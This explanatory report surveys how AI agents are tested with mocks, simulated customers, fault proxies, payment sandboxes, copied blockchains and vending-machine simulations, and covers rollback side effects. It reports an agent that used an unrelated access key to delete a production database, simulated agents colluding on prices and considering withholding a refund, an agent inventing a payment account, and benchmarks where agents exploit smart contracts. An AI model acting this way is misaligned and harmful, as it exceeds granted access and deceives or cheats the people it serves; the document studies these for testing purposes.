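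*MCP-Persona* (2026) directly compared a mock written as code with the real service, using 50 real exchanges with Lark, an office application. Half of these exchanges had ended in failure. For each one, it reconstructed Lark's state just before the call, loaded that state into the mock, and compared the mock's reply with Lark's. On two measures of text similarity, the mock scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator, which tended to return generic error messages.

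Including failures was a good choice because agents use error messages to decide what to do next. But text similarity is a weak test of a mock calendar, since two confirmations that differ only in the time describe different bookings. Reconstructing each state from a real exchange also avoids one of the hardest problems testers face in normal use, which is inventing a realistic starting state. Even a mock with perfect rules will give misleading results if its inbox or calendar is too tidy.

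### Simulated customers

Many agent tests also replace the human user. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people, who received the same instructions and talked to the same agent across 165 tasks. The paper compares their conversations with those of 31 simulated customers.

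The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models than with people because the models were more polite and gave more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, and the agent can then fail by forgetting to ask for the order number. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, which removes that chance to fail.

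Four models trained specifically to imitate people had the opposite effect, lowering success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following their role as customers. Some introduced themselves as the customer service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

Better instructions did not solve the problem in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its similarity to people, combining its behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings the simulator gave. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told one model about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

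People also disagreed with the automatic grader, which compares the final database with the expected one. Of the conversations the grader failed, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. The grader may still be right in these cases, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, or annoyed by a correct refusal.

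The participants were playing a role and had not lost $10 of their own money, so real customers may be even less patient. The main comparison also used only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the agents keep the same ranking.

### Putting faults back in

Most substitutes are more reliable than the services they replace. A mock on the tester's own machine rarely times out, so the test won't show what the agent does when a real service fails. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work. Because it changes only the traffic, the tester doesn't have to modify the agent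 or the website.

Researchers tested agents based on GPT-4o on three benchmarks: WebArena, which uses replicas of websites, REAL, which imitates popular websites, and WebVoyager, which uses live ones. They then repeated the tests after telling the agents to refresh the page when they saw a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
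|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

Many agents gave up when a person would have tried again. On WebArena, the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to about 3 under either fault. Instructing agents to refresh almost eliminated the loss on WebVoyager but did not help with network errors on REAL, so the effect depends on both the model and the software around it. GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents may recover much better.

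These figures apply only when a fault occurs, so a tester also needs to know how often faults occur. If network errors affected 2% of WebArena tasks, the overall success rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 12.2%. Kara and colleagues chose faults that earlier studies had found to be common, but did not set the faults' frequency to match a particular website.

Retrying a booking is also riskier than retrying a page read. The calendar service may save a call but fail to deliver the confirmation, and an agent that retries without checking the calendar will book the call twice. A tester could study this by combining a fault proxy with a mock that has its own database. The proxy would let the booking through but replace the reply with an error, and the tester would then count the bookings in the database. Recorded replies could not support this test because they give the agent no calendar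 to check.

Clean test sites also leave out hostile content. Kara and colleagues used the proxy to add a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. The GPT-4o agent clicked it in 109 of REAL's 112 tasks.

### Do realism, reproducibility and scale conflict?

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebForge* that earlier browser benchmarks could not be realistic, reproducible and large at the same time. Live websites are realistic, but they change. Nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark based on real sites, went out of date within two years. Private copies stay the same but lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the open web. Both take a lot of human work. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 hours to build, or roughly 17 hours per task.

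WebForge uses four language-model agents to create tasks and websites for testing. The first plans a task, the second builds a website for it, the third adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, and the fourth checks in a real browser that the task can be solved. The finished website is a set of static files, so a tester can open it without running a server. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the final check.

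The other benchmarks in this section provide a test of the supposed conflict.

| System | What answers the agent | Can a tester restore the same environment? | Human work per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Real MCP servers, many connected to live services | Only the containers | 4.6 hours |
| MCPMark | Live services and local software | Fully for local software, partly for live services | 3 to 5 hours |
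| Toolathlon | Live services and replicas | Fully for replicas, partly for live services | 4 to 6 hours, plus checking |
| WEFT | Generated programs with databases | Yes | Mostly automated |
| WebForge | Generated static websites | Yes | Automated |

The table suggests that the number of tasks depends mainly on budget. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use real MCP servers, and they took about 4,600 hours of expert work. A team with more money could write more, and language models can already do part of the writing.

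Realism and reproducibility conflict more when someone else runs the service. Google can change Google Calendar on any day, and other people can book the same hour while the agent is working. These events are part of what makes the real service difficult, so a tester who removes them to make trials identical is no longer testing the agent under real conditions. The conflict is weaker for software that testers can run themselves. WebArena's websites are real software and can still be reset to the same state, although they stay at an old version and have no real users.

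WebForge clearly achieves reproducibility and scale, but its realism is harder to judge. The websites contain real images and data, and the added pop-ups address one known weakness of private copies. However, the sites store their state in the agent's own browser. If the shop's call were a WebForge task, the booking would exist only there, so the test couldn't include a colleague taking the 3:00 slot first or a server accepting the booking and then losing the reply. The tester would also have to clear the browser's storage between trials.

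Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations, which scored between 12.7% and 75.9%. This range shows that the tasks distinguish between models, but tasks that don't resemble real website use could do that too. Their main experiments don't compare the generated websites with live ones. To test the claim of realism, someone would have to write matching tasks for both, run the same agents many times on each, and check whether the agents keep their ranking and make the same kinds of mistake.

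## Rehearsing payments, trades and blockchain transactions

Testers usually rehearse an agent's financial actions with a payment company's test mode, simulated trading, or a private copy of a blockchain. These methods reproduce records and rules well, but mostly leave out how other parties would respond. A bank can refuse a card payment, and other traders can change their prices in response to a large order, so a test can mislead testers about the results of an agent's actions even when its accounts are correct.

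### A card payment from approval to dispute

Stripe's sandbox, the current form of its test mode, reproduces some stages of the customer's original $80 payment to the shop better than others.

| Stage | What happens with real money | What the sandbox does |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The customer's bank approves the payment and reserves $80 | Approves or declines according to the test card number, without contacting a bank |
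| Capture | The shop claims all or part of the reserved money | Records the capture as the live service would |
| Settlement | The banks transfer the money through the card network, and Stripe pays the shop | Updates a test balance, but no money moves |
| Refund | The shop sends money back to the card | Records a refund, including one that fails later |
| Dispute | The customer asks the bank to take the payment back, and the bank decides | Opens a dispute for certain card numbers, with an outcome that the tester selects |

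The best way to correct an overcharge depends on whether the payment has been captured. If the agent notices the extra $10 delivery fee after authorization but before capture, it can capture only $70, and the customer's bank releases the rest. After capture, the shop has to issue a refund. A tester can set up both situations in the sandbox and check which correction the agent chooses.

Test card numbers make rare events easy to rehearse. Payments with one number always succeed, payments with another are always declined for insufficient funds, and payments with a third lead to a dispute. The tester can see what the agent does after a declined payment, but not how often real banks would decline the shop's customers. Disputes are even less realistic. A real bank reads the shop's evidence before deciding who keeps the money, but in the sandbox a fixed phrase in the evidence determines the result,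 so the tester has to grade the agent's argument some other way.

A short sandbox trial also misses problems that take time to appear. A customer can often dispute a card payment for about four months. If the agent gives a charge a description that the customer won't recognize, which is a common cause of disputes, a ten-minute trial will still end with the right balance.

Stripe holds the sandbox's records, so the tester can't restore them from a snapshot. Instead, a script can create a new test customer with an $80 payment before each trial.

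### Simulated trading and the price of a large order

Paper trading means recording imaginary trades at current market prices. A tester can also replay past prices, so an agent can trade through a year in an afternoon. Both methods work reasonably well for small orders, because buying ten shares of a large company hardly affects the price. A large order uses up the shares on offer at the best price, so the buyer pays more for the rest, an effect traders call market impact.

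Suppose an agent wants 10,000 shares, and the latest price is $10.00. Sellers are offering the following:

| Price | Shares on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| $10.05 | 2,000 | $20,100 |
| $10.10 | 3,000 | $30,300 |
| $10.20 | 4,000 | $40,800 |

A simple simulator fills the agent's order for all 10,000 shares at the latest price, $10.00, for a total of $100,000. In the market, they would cost $101,200, or $10.12 each. If the recorded price then rises to $10.10 and the agent sells, the simulator shows a profit of $1,000. The real trade would have lost $200 even if the agent could sell every share at $10.10, and a sale of that size would probably push the price down.

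A better simulator stores all the offers and calculates the $101,200 correctly, but it can't determine what would have happened next, because the recorded prices come from a market in which the agent never placed its order. After seeing such a large purchase, some sellers might have raised their prices, and others might have offered more shares.

Traders often estimate market impact with a rule of thumb, σ√(*Q*/*V*), where σ is the stock's typical daily price movement, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the number of shares that trade in a day. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the daily volume would shift the price by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large by about 0.4%. Subtracting this estimate from simulated profits is crude, but usually better than assuming no impact.

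Replaying past prices has another weakness when the trader is a language model. If the prices predate the end of the model's training, its training data may already include which companies did well.

### Copying a blockchain at a chosen block

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add transactions in groups called blocks. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the record also contains smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and carry out trades or loans automatically. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that these blockchains process one transaction at a time, and that every computer that starts from the same state and runs the same transactions gets the same result.

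A blockchain is much easier to copy than a bank because its software and complete state are public. A tester chooses a block by number and starts a private chain from it. The program that runs the private chain doesn't need to download everything, because it can fetch a balance or a contract's data when a transaction reads it. These values come from an archive node, a computer that keeps past states. The program stores any changes locally, similar to the copy-on-write technique that containers use. Discarding those changes returns every balance, contract and debt on the chain exactly to its starting value.

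The copy also reproduces some of the market impact that paper trading misses, because many blockchain exchanges calculate prices with a formula. One common type holds a pool of two currencies and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 2,000,000 digital dollars, so the price is $2,000 per ether. An agent sells 100 ether to the pool, which now holds 1,100. To keep the product at 2 billion, the pool must retain $1,818,182, so it pays the agent $181,818, or about $1,818 per ether before fees. The private copy calculates the same payout as the live exchange because it runs the same contract on the same balances.

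The copy becomes less realistic after this trade. The pool's price is now about $1,653, well below the price elsewhere. On the live chain, other traders' programs would soon buy the cheap ether and push the price back towards $2,000. Nobody does this on the copy, so if the agent sells another 100 ether, it receives only $151,515. On the live chain, it might have received close to $181,818 again after a short wait. The absence of other traders can also help the agent, because on a live chain they can often see a transaction before it enters a block and trade ahead of it.

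Some contracts also depend on price feeds, which outside operators update with prices from other markets. The copy contains the last price before the chosen block and receives no updates. If the tester moves the copy's clock forward by a day, a lending contract may use the old price, or block new loans because the price is out of date. The tester can add later blocks and replay the real transactions from them, but the people who made those transactions won't respond to anything the agent has done.

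These gaps matter less when everything happens in one transaction, because no other trader can act in the middle of it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents almost entirely on such cases, and acknowledges that it leaves out attacks that take several transactions or depend on delays in price feeds.

### What agents did on private chains

Several benchmarks use private chains to test whether agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. For SCONE-bench, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each trial runs in a container with a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block. The agent has 60 minutes and starts with 1,000,000 units of the chain's currency. It succeeds if its attack increases that balance by at least 0.1 units.

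With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Xiao and colleagues also counted the later thefts separately, because the models' training data might have included accounts of the older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 20 later cases, taking $3.7 million.

The success rate is more informative than the dollar total. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money that models took in the later cases, so a model's total depends heavily on whether it solves those two. Xiao and colleagues also converted the stolen currency at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft. This assumes that a thief could sell all of it without lowering the rate, an assumption also built into simple paper-trading programs.

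The researchers then tested agents on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue, and the GPT-5 run cost $3,476. Four days after one flaw was discovered, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000, which is good evidence that the weakness found on the private chain was real. An independent rescuer recovered the money put at risk by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. The simulated revenue doesn't account for such competition from other attackers and rescuers.

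EVMbench, by OpenAI and its partners, uses a simpler starting state. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws from 40 security audits. Agents attack contracts on a clean local chain without the live chain's balances and surrounding contracts, though mocks sometimes replace what is missing. The harness blocks unsafe commands because software for private chains often lets a user set any balance directly. To grade an attack, it replays the agent's transactions one after another in a separate container, so attacks that need precise timing are out of scope. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

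| Test | Starting state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 405 contracts | Copy of the live chain | At least one of ten models succeeded on 207 |
| EVMbench, attack tasks | Clean local chain | GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 thefts from 2026 | Copy from one block before the theft | Five agents had no successes in 110 pairings of agent and theft |
| CyberChainBench, 200 thefts | Copy of the live chain | GPT-5.5 took 43.7% of the real thief's profit on average, with each case capped at 100% |

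All five agents failed, which is surprising because one used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one that solved 13 of 20 recent cases in SCONE-bench. Peng and colleagues gave each agent up to six hours per theft and observed that agents spent most of that time reading code and chain data without settling on a plan.

The agents received different amounts of help, which may explain much of the gap. SCONE-bench gives the agent the contract's code and token balances, a tool for finding good trading routes, and plenty of starting money. Peng and colleagues' agents received no hints and had to collect the chain data and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. CyberChainBench specifies which function contains the flaw and the type of flaw. Scores from two benchmarks can therefore measure different tasks even when both start from equally exact copies of the chain.

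Newer models are also better at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts that happened after every model's training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next model.

A copied chain can test repairs as well as attacks. Huang and colleagues install an agent's repaired contract on the copy and replay the original theft, which must fail. They then replay ordinary past transactions, which must still work, because a contract that rejected every request would pass the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the theft in 98.9% of cases, but they blocked it and also let the ordinary transactions through in only 1.1%.

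### A simulated shop and a real one

An agent that handles single payments correctly may still bankrupt a business over several months. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests for this by having an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. The agent negotiates with suppliers by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The simulation calculates sales from factors such as price, weather and season, and the agent's score is its final bank balance.

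In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (± $1,181), so five runs are too few to tell which of those two is better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra averaged about a quarter of that.

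In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop with some simulated elements in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how simulated results carry over to a real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about the first month, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Simulated, by email | Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the email tool could not send real emails |
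| Customers | Calculated sales, plus complaints by email | Anthropic's employees, who could talk to the agent on Slack |
| Stocking | A tool call | Andon Labs' staff |
| Repetition | Five runs per model | One continuous run |

Claudius lost money largely because of its conversations with customers. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free products. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss. An employee pointed out that it was charging $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a neighboring fridge, but it kept the price. A simulation that represents customers only as a sales calculation leaves out these conversations.

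Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds to the simulation. The original Vending-Bench had none of these.

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. The shop's weekly losses largely disappeared, but it ran into problems that a designer would be unlikely to anticipate. One employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. According to Futurism, an agent with $1,000 in a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal* bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

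The improvement in the second phase is hard to explain because Anthropic changed many things at once. It upgraded the model, rewrote the instructions, showed Claudius what each item had cost, required it to research prices, and added the chief executive agent. Employees also grew tired of asking for discounts. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of this agent. Separating the causes would require running several similar shops with one change each, and at least one shop with no changes for comparison.

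Running a single shop also can't show how common a strange event is. On March 31 and April 1, 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. In a sandbox, a tester could restart from just before the episode fifty times and count how often it recurred. The real office can't be reset this way because the employees would remember what happened.

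More real businesses followed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, with over $14,000 in sales, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had grown into shops and cafés within a year. For one of these, Andon Market in San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, and people had to help with the lease and permits (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026).

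The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an account of a September visit, under a headline that describes a shop with no customers that is losing money fast. These losses don't show that the simulation overestimates agents. Luna started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the simulation's ten best models, and the shop's rent is about $250 a day, compared with $2 for the simulated machine. A human manager might have lost money there too.

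Simulations can also reveal behavior that nobody has noticed in a real shop. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a simulated contest in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Opus 4.6 considering whether to withhold a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer. In a simulation, Andon Labs can measure how often agents behave this way without cheating a real customer.

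### When a payment becomes final

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. If a customer had done so and the account had belonged to a stranger, the customer's ability to recover the money would have depended partly on whether the payment was final. A payment becomes final when the system that carried it no longer allows anyone to reverse it.

People call a payment irreversible for different reasons:

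| Kind of irreversibility | What prevents a reversal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The law or the payment system's rules treat the transfer as complete, even if the sender later goes bankrupt | A large transfer that two banks have settled through a central bank |
| Technical | Nobody is able to change the record | An old transfer on a blockchain |
| Practical | The payer has a right to the money but can't get it back | A payment to a fraudster who has spent it and disappeared |

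A transaction can be final in one sense but not in another. Nobody can delete a transfer of stolen ether, but a court can order the thief to return the ether through a new payment, which would be a compensating action. Settlement doesn't make a card payment final for the shop, because the customer's bank can still take the money back after a dispute, even if the shop received it weeks ago.

A blockchain transaction takes time to become technically final. The network sometimes drops a very recent block and replaces it with another, which may not contain the same transfers. On Ethereum, a block normally becomes final after about 15 minutes. If it were reversed after that, the participants responsible would lose at least a third of all the currency deposited as security.

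No transfer is final on a private copy of a blockchain, since the tester can return to an earlier block at any time. But the copy never drops a block by itself, as a live chain can, so an agent that ships goods as soon as a payment appears will do well in every ordinary trial. To expose this mistake, the tester can give the agent time to ship, then roll the chain back one block to remove the payment and continue without it. An agent that waits for finality will still have the goods.

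## Effects that a reset cannot reach

A tester can erase a payment on a private blockchain by rolling the chain back, but a rollback cannot bring back a parcel that a shop has already sent to a real customer. Engineers who design crash recovery call this the output commit problem. A system can roll back its own parts, but not an outside party that has already received its output.

### The output commit problem

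Elnozahy and colleagues define the outside world as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. Their examples are a printer, which cannot undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has paid out. The boundary therefore depends on what the recovery software can restore, so a database on another continent may be inside the system even though a printer on the same desk is outside it.

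Suppose a cash machine pays out $100, and the bank's computer crashes before saving the withdrawal. The computer restarts from its last saved state, in which the $100 is still in the account, but the customer has the cash. To prevent this, the system has to make sure it can recover the state that produced an output before it releases that output. Here it would save the withdrawal before paying, so the customer would wait slightly longer.

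A rerun can also contradict what people have already seen. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, describe a program that flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. It rolls back, flips again and prints "tails". Either result would be correct, but no correct run prints both. They call a recovery consistent if everything the user saw, before and after the crash, could have come from a single run without a failure.

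Their definition ignores duplicates because preventing them is very hard and users can probably overlook them. Ignoring them is reasonable when a line of text appears twice on a screen, but not when a shop pays a refund twice.

Testers also want a different result from a rollback than the bank's engineers do. The engineers want the system to continue with records that match the cash it has paid out, and they can achieve this by saving the withdrawal before the machine dispenses the money. A tester wants the next trial to begin as if the cash had never left the machine, and saving more state doesn't help with that.

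### Why the tester cannot go back

The tester's difficulty follows from three premises:

1. Returning exactly to an earlier state means returning everyone and everything that holds information from after that moment.
2. Some of those people and systems are outside the tester's power to restore.
3. The agent's action has reached at least one of them.

If all three are true, the tester can't return exactly to the earlier state.

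Premise 1 extends a rule that Elnozahy and colleagues state for programs that exchange messages. If the sender rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must roll back to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise, their combined state includes a message that was received but never sent, which can't happen in a correct run. The receiver's rollback may force other programs to roll back too, sometimes to the beginning. In the shop task, an exact return would also have to restore the earlier state of the customer who read the email and of anyone the customer told about it.

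Containing an action makes premise 3 false. If the refund request goes to a mock, it never reaches the bank or the customer, and the tester can restore everything it does reach.

A reset can still undo an action that the harness has withheld. For example, the harness can hold an agent's email to a customer in an outbox until the trial ends, and the tester can then delete it. If the tester releases the email instead, the customer receives it and a reset can no longer undo it. Withholding also limits what the trial can include, because an agent that needs the customer's answer to continue won't get one during the trial.

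Compensation rejects premise 1 but not premises 2 and 3. It requires a return to a state that is good enough, rather than to the exact earlier state. For example, a new $10 charge can restore the shop's earlier balance, even if the customer remembers what happened. Sagas, which pair each step of a long transaction with a step that cancels it, rely on this weaker standard.

The weaker standard is often enough for repeatability. A later trial needs the same starting conditions only where a difference could affect it, so a customer's memory of an email doesn't matter for repeatability if the next trial involves a different customer. But a repeatable test can still do harm. If fifty trials each refund $10 to a different real customer, every trial may start from equivalent conditions, but the shop has still lost $500. A tester therefore has to ask separately whether an effect will change later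 trials and whether it will harm somebody.

### Six kinds of effect that escape

The hardest effects to notice are those where the visible state goes back to normal.

| Kind of effect | Hard case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records on an external service | The agent opens a ticket at a supplier's support desk, then deletes it | An entry in the supplier's audit log and a gap in its ticket numbers |
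| Settled money | The agent sends $10 to the wrong customer, who sends it back | Any fees, and two lines on the customer's bank statement |
| Disclosed information | The agent posts a customer's address on a public forum and removes it a minute later | An unknown number of readers and copies |
| Used-up credentials | The agent logs in with a one-time code, and the tester restores a snapshot from before the login | A code that looks unused in the sandbox but no longer works |
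| Reactions of people or programs | The agent orders 500 boxes and cancels within the hour | Cardboard that the supplier's software has already ordered |
| Traces | Fifty trials look up prices on another shop's website | A smaller request allowance, or a ban on the tester's account |

Compensation works much better for money than for information. A second payment can cancel the first in the accounts, even if the first was final. A follow-up message can correct a false statement, but it can't remove what a reader learned from a true one, such as a customer's real address.

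Traces left on outside services can make trials fail together. Suppose a price service allows 1,000 requests a day, and a tester runs 50 trials in one day that each make 30 requests. The allowance runs out during the 34th trial, so that trial and the remaining 16 get the same error. Even a perfect reset of the sandbox does not restore the allowance, because the service counts requests by account. If the service bans the account, the disruption lasts longer and can affect colleagues who use the account for other work.

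A reset can also delete the tester's record of an action while an outside party keeps its own. If a supplier asks a week later why somebody opened and deleted a ticket, the log that explains it may have been in a container that no longer exists. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, argues that an agent's external commitments must stay traceable to the internal records that authorized them. For a tester, this means storing the harness's log where the reset cannot delete it. The survey classified 435 works and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes.

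### Reading can change things too

Many harnesses let an agent read without permission and require approval only for changes, but some requests that look like reading also change what they read.

Suppose the overcharged customer sends a photo of the receipt through a link that works only once. The agent downloads the photo, and then the tester restores a snapshot from just before the download. The restore removes the photo from the sandbox, but the link remains expired. The next agent can't see the receipt, although neither agent tried to change anything.

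Other examples are less obvious. Opening an email may load an invisible image that notifies the sender. Fetching the next job from a shared queue may remove the job, so nobody else receives it. A search on an external website reveals the agent's query to the site's owner.

These requests also make a common shortcut unsafe. DeltaBox repeats read-only commands after a rollback instead of saving a snapshot after each one, which is safe for files in its own folder. But if one of those commands opened the customer's link, repeating it would return the expired page.

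Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty for input from the outside world, which a recovering program may not be able to get again. The usual solution is to save each input in reliable storage before the program processes it. A tester can have the harness keep a copy of the photo outside the part of the sandbox that is reset, and supply it in later trials. The copy can't restore the link, so a test of how agents handle the link would need a new link for each trial.

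### How restoring an agent can repeat a payment

A reset that leaves an outside effect in place can also cause the agent to repeat the effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that a user has asked to send Bob $500.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference for the transfer and sends the money.
3. A service that should confirm the receipt sends back a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
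4. The harness restores the checkpoint, which contains no record of the transfer.
5. The agent sends $500 again under a new reference, and Bob now has $1,000.

The bank catches duplicate payments by checking their references, so it treats two payments with different references as genuine. In this example Bob runs the confirmation service, so the crash might be deliberate.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Qwen3-32B. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The true rate of duplicates is above 74% with a restore and below 26% without one, each with 95% confidence.

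The exact rate may not apply to other agents, because the test used one small model and one harness. Zheng and colleagues also don't report a test in which the agent could check the account's recent transfers before paying. A careful agent might check and notice that $500 had just gone to Bob, but it would have no particular reason to, since nothing in its restored context suggests that it has already paid.

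### Why ordinary retry safeguards fail

Engineers have used safeguards against repeated requests for decades, and these work well when the sender is an ordinary program. Zheng and colleagues list three kinds, all of which rely on a retry being identical to the original request.

To prevent duplicate payments, the bank uses a unique reference for each request. It stores the reference with the result, and if the same reference arrives again, it returns the stored result without moving any money. This works if the sender keeps the reference and reuses it. The restored agent no longer has its reference, which it chose after the checkpoint, so it makes up a new one and the bank treats the repeated request as new.

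A second safeguard records unpredictable values, such as random numbers and clock readings, and reuses them during the retry. This would preserve the reference if a separate tool had generated it. But when the model writes the reference as part of its answer, the model's output is also unpredictable, even at temperature 0.

The third safeguard requires the program that directs the work to take the same steps in the same order every time. Recovery software can then compare the retry with its log and skip the steps that have already happened. But an agent may check Bob's details first in one run and send the money immediately in another, so its steps don't match the log.

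Playing back the model's recorded answers after a crash would solve all three problems, because the agent would send an identical request. But people often restore an agent because they want it to choose differently, and playback would prevent that.

The bank can't tell whether a payment is a duplicate just by comparing requests. A user might owe Bob $500 twice, so rejecting every second payment of the same amount would block genuine ones. The bank would need to know whether both requests came from the same instruction, and the rollback has erased the agent's record of that.

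Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the state that the harness restores. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change in every run, such as references and times, and compares those that express what the user wants, such as a payment's amount and recipient. If the calls mean the same thing, the agent receives the recorded reply and no money moves. If they differ, the system blocks the new call until somebody explicitly starts a separate branch.

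Zheng and colleagues have not yet evaluated this system. The comparison could also go wrong in either direction. If the second model mistakes a new debt to Bob for a repeat of the old one, Bob doesn't get paid, but the agent receives a confirmation suggesting he was.

A restored agent may hold a single-use approval that it has already used but has no record of using. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that did so rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

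### Duplicates in 12 agent frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used frameworks and tools for agents. Users or developers had reported repeated or leftover side effects in all 12, and none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. In CrewAI, a team of agents ran twice and sent its emails both times. In n8n, which connects online services, retries charged customers repeatedly. Undoing one agent's work in the code editor Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Google warns in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit that rewinding a session doesn't undo changes to external systems.

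These reports show that duplicates happen in practice, but not how often, because users rarely report runs that go well. Some duplicates also occurred without restoring a checkpoint, when a framework called a tool twice during normal operation, for example after a user approved the call. Khan's tests of five frameworks, which counted effects directly, are better evidence about what happens after a crash.

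If the sandbox can reach a real payment service, there will be at least as many payments as trials, and possibly more. The tester has to count them in the service's own records, because the agent's restored history may include only one.

### PocketOS and the deleted database

In April 2026, an agent working in a test environment deleted real data belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

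The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. When some login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the volume that held the production database and the backups Railway stored there. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday, April 24.

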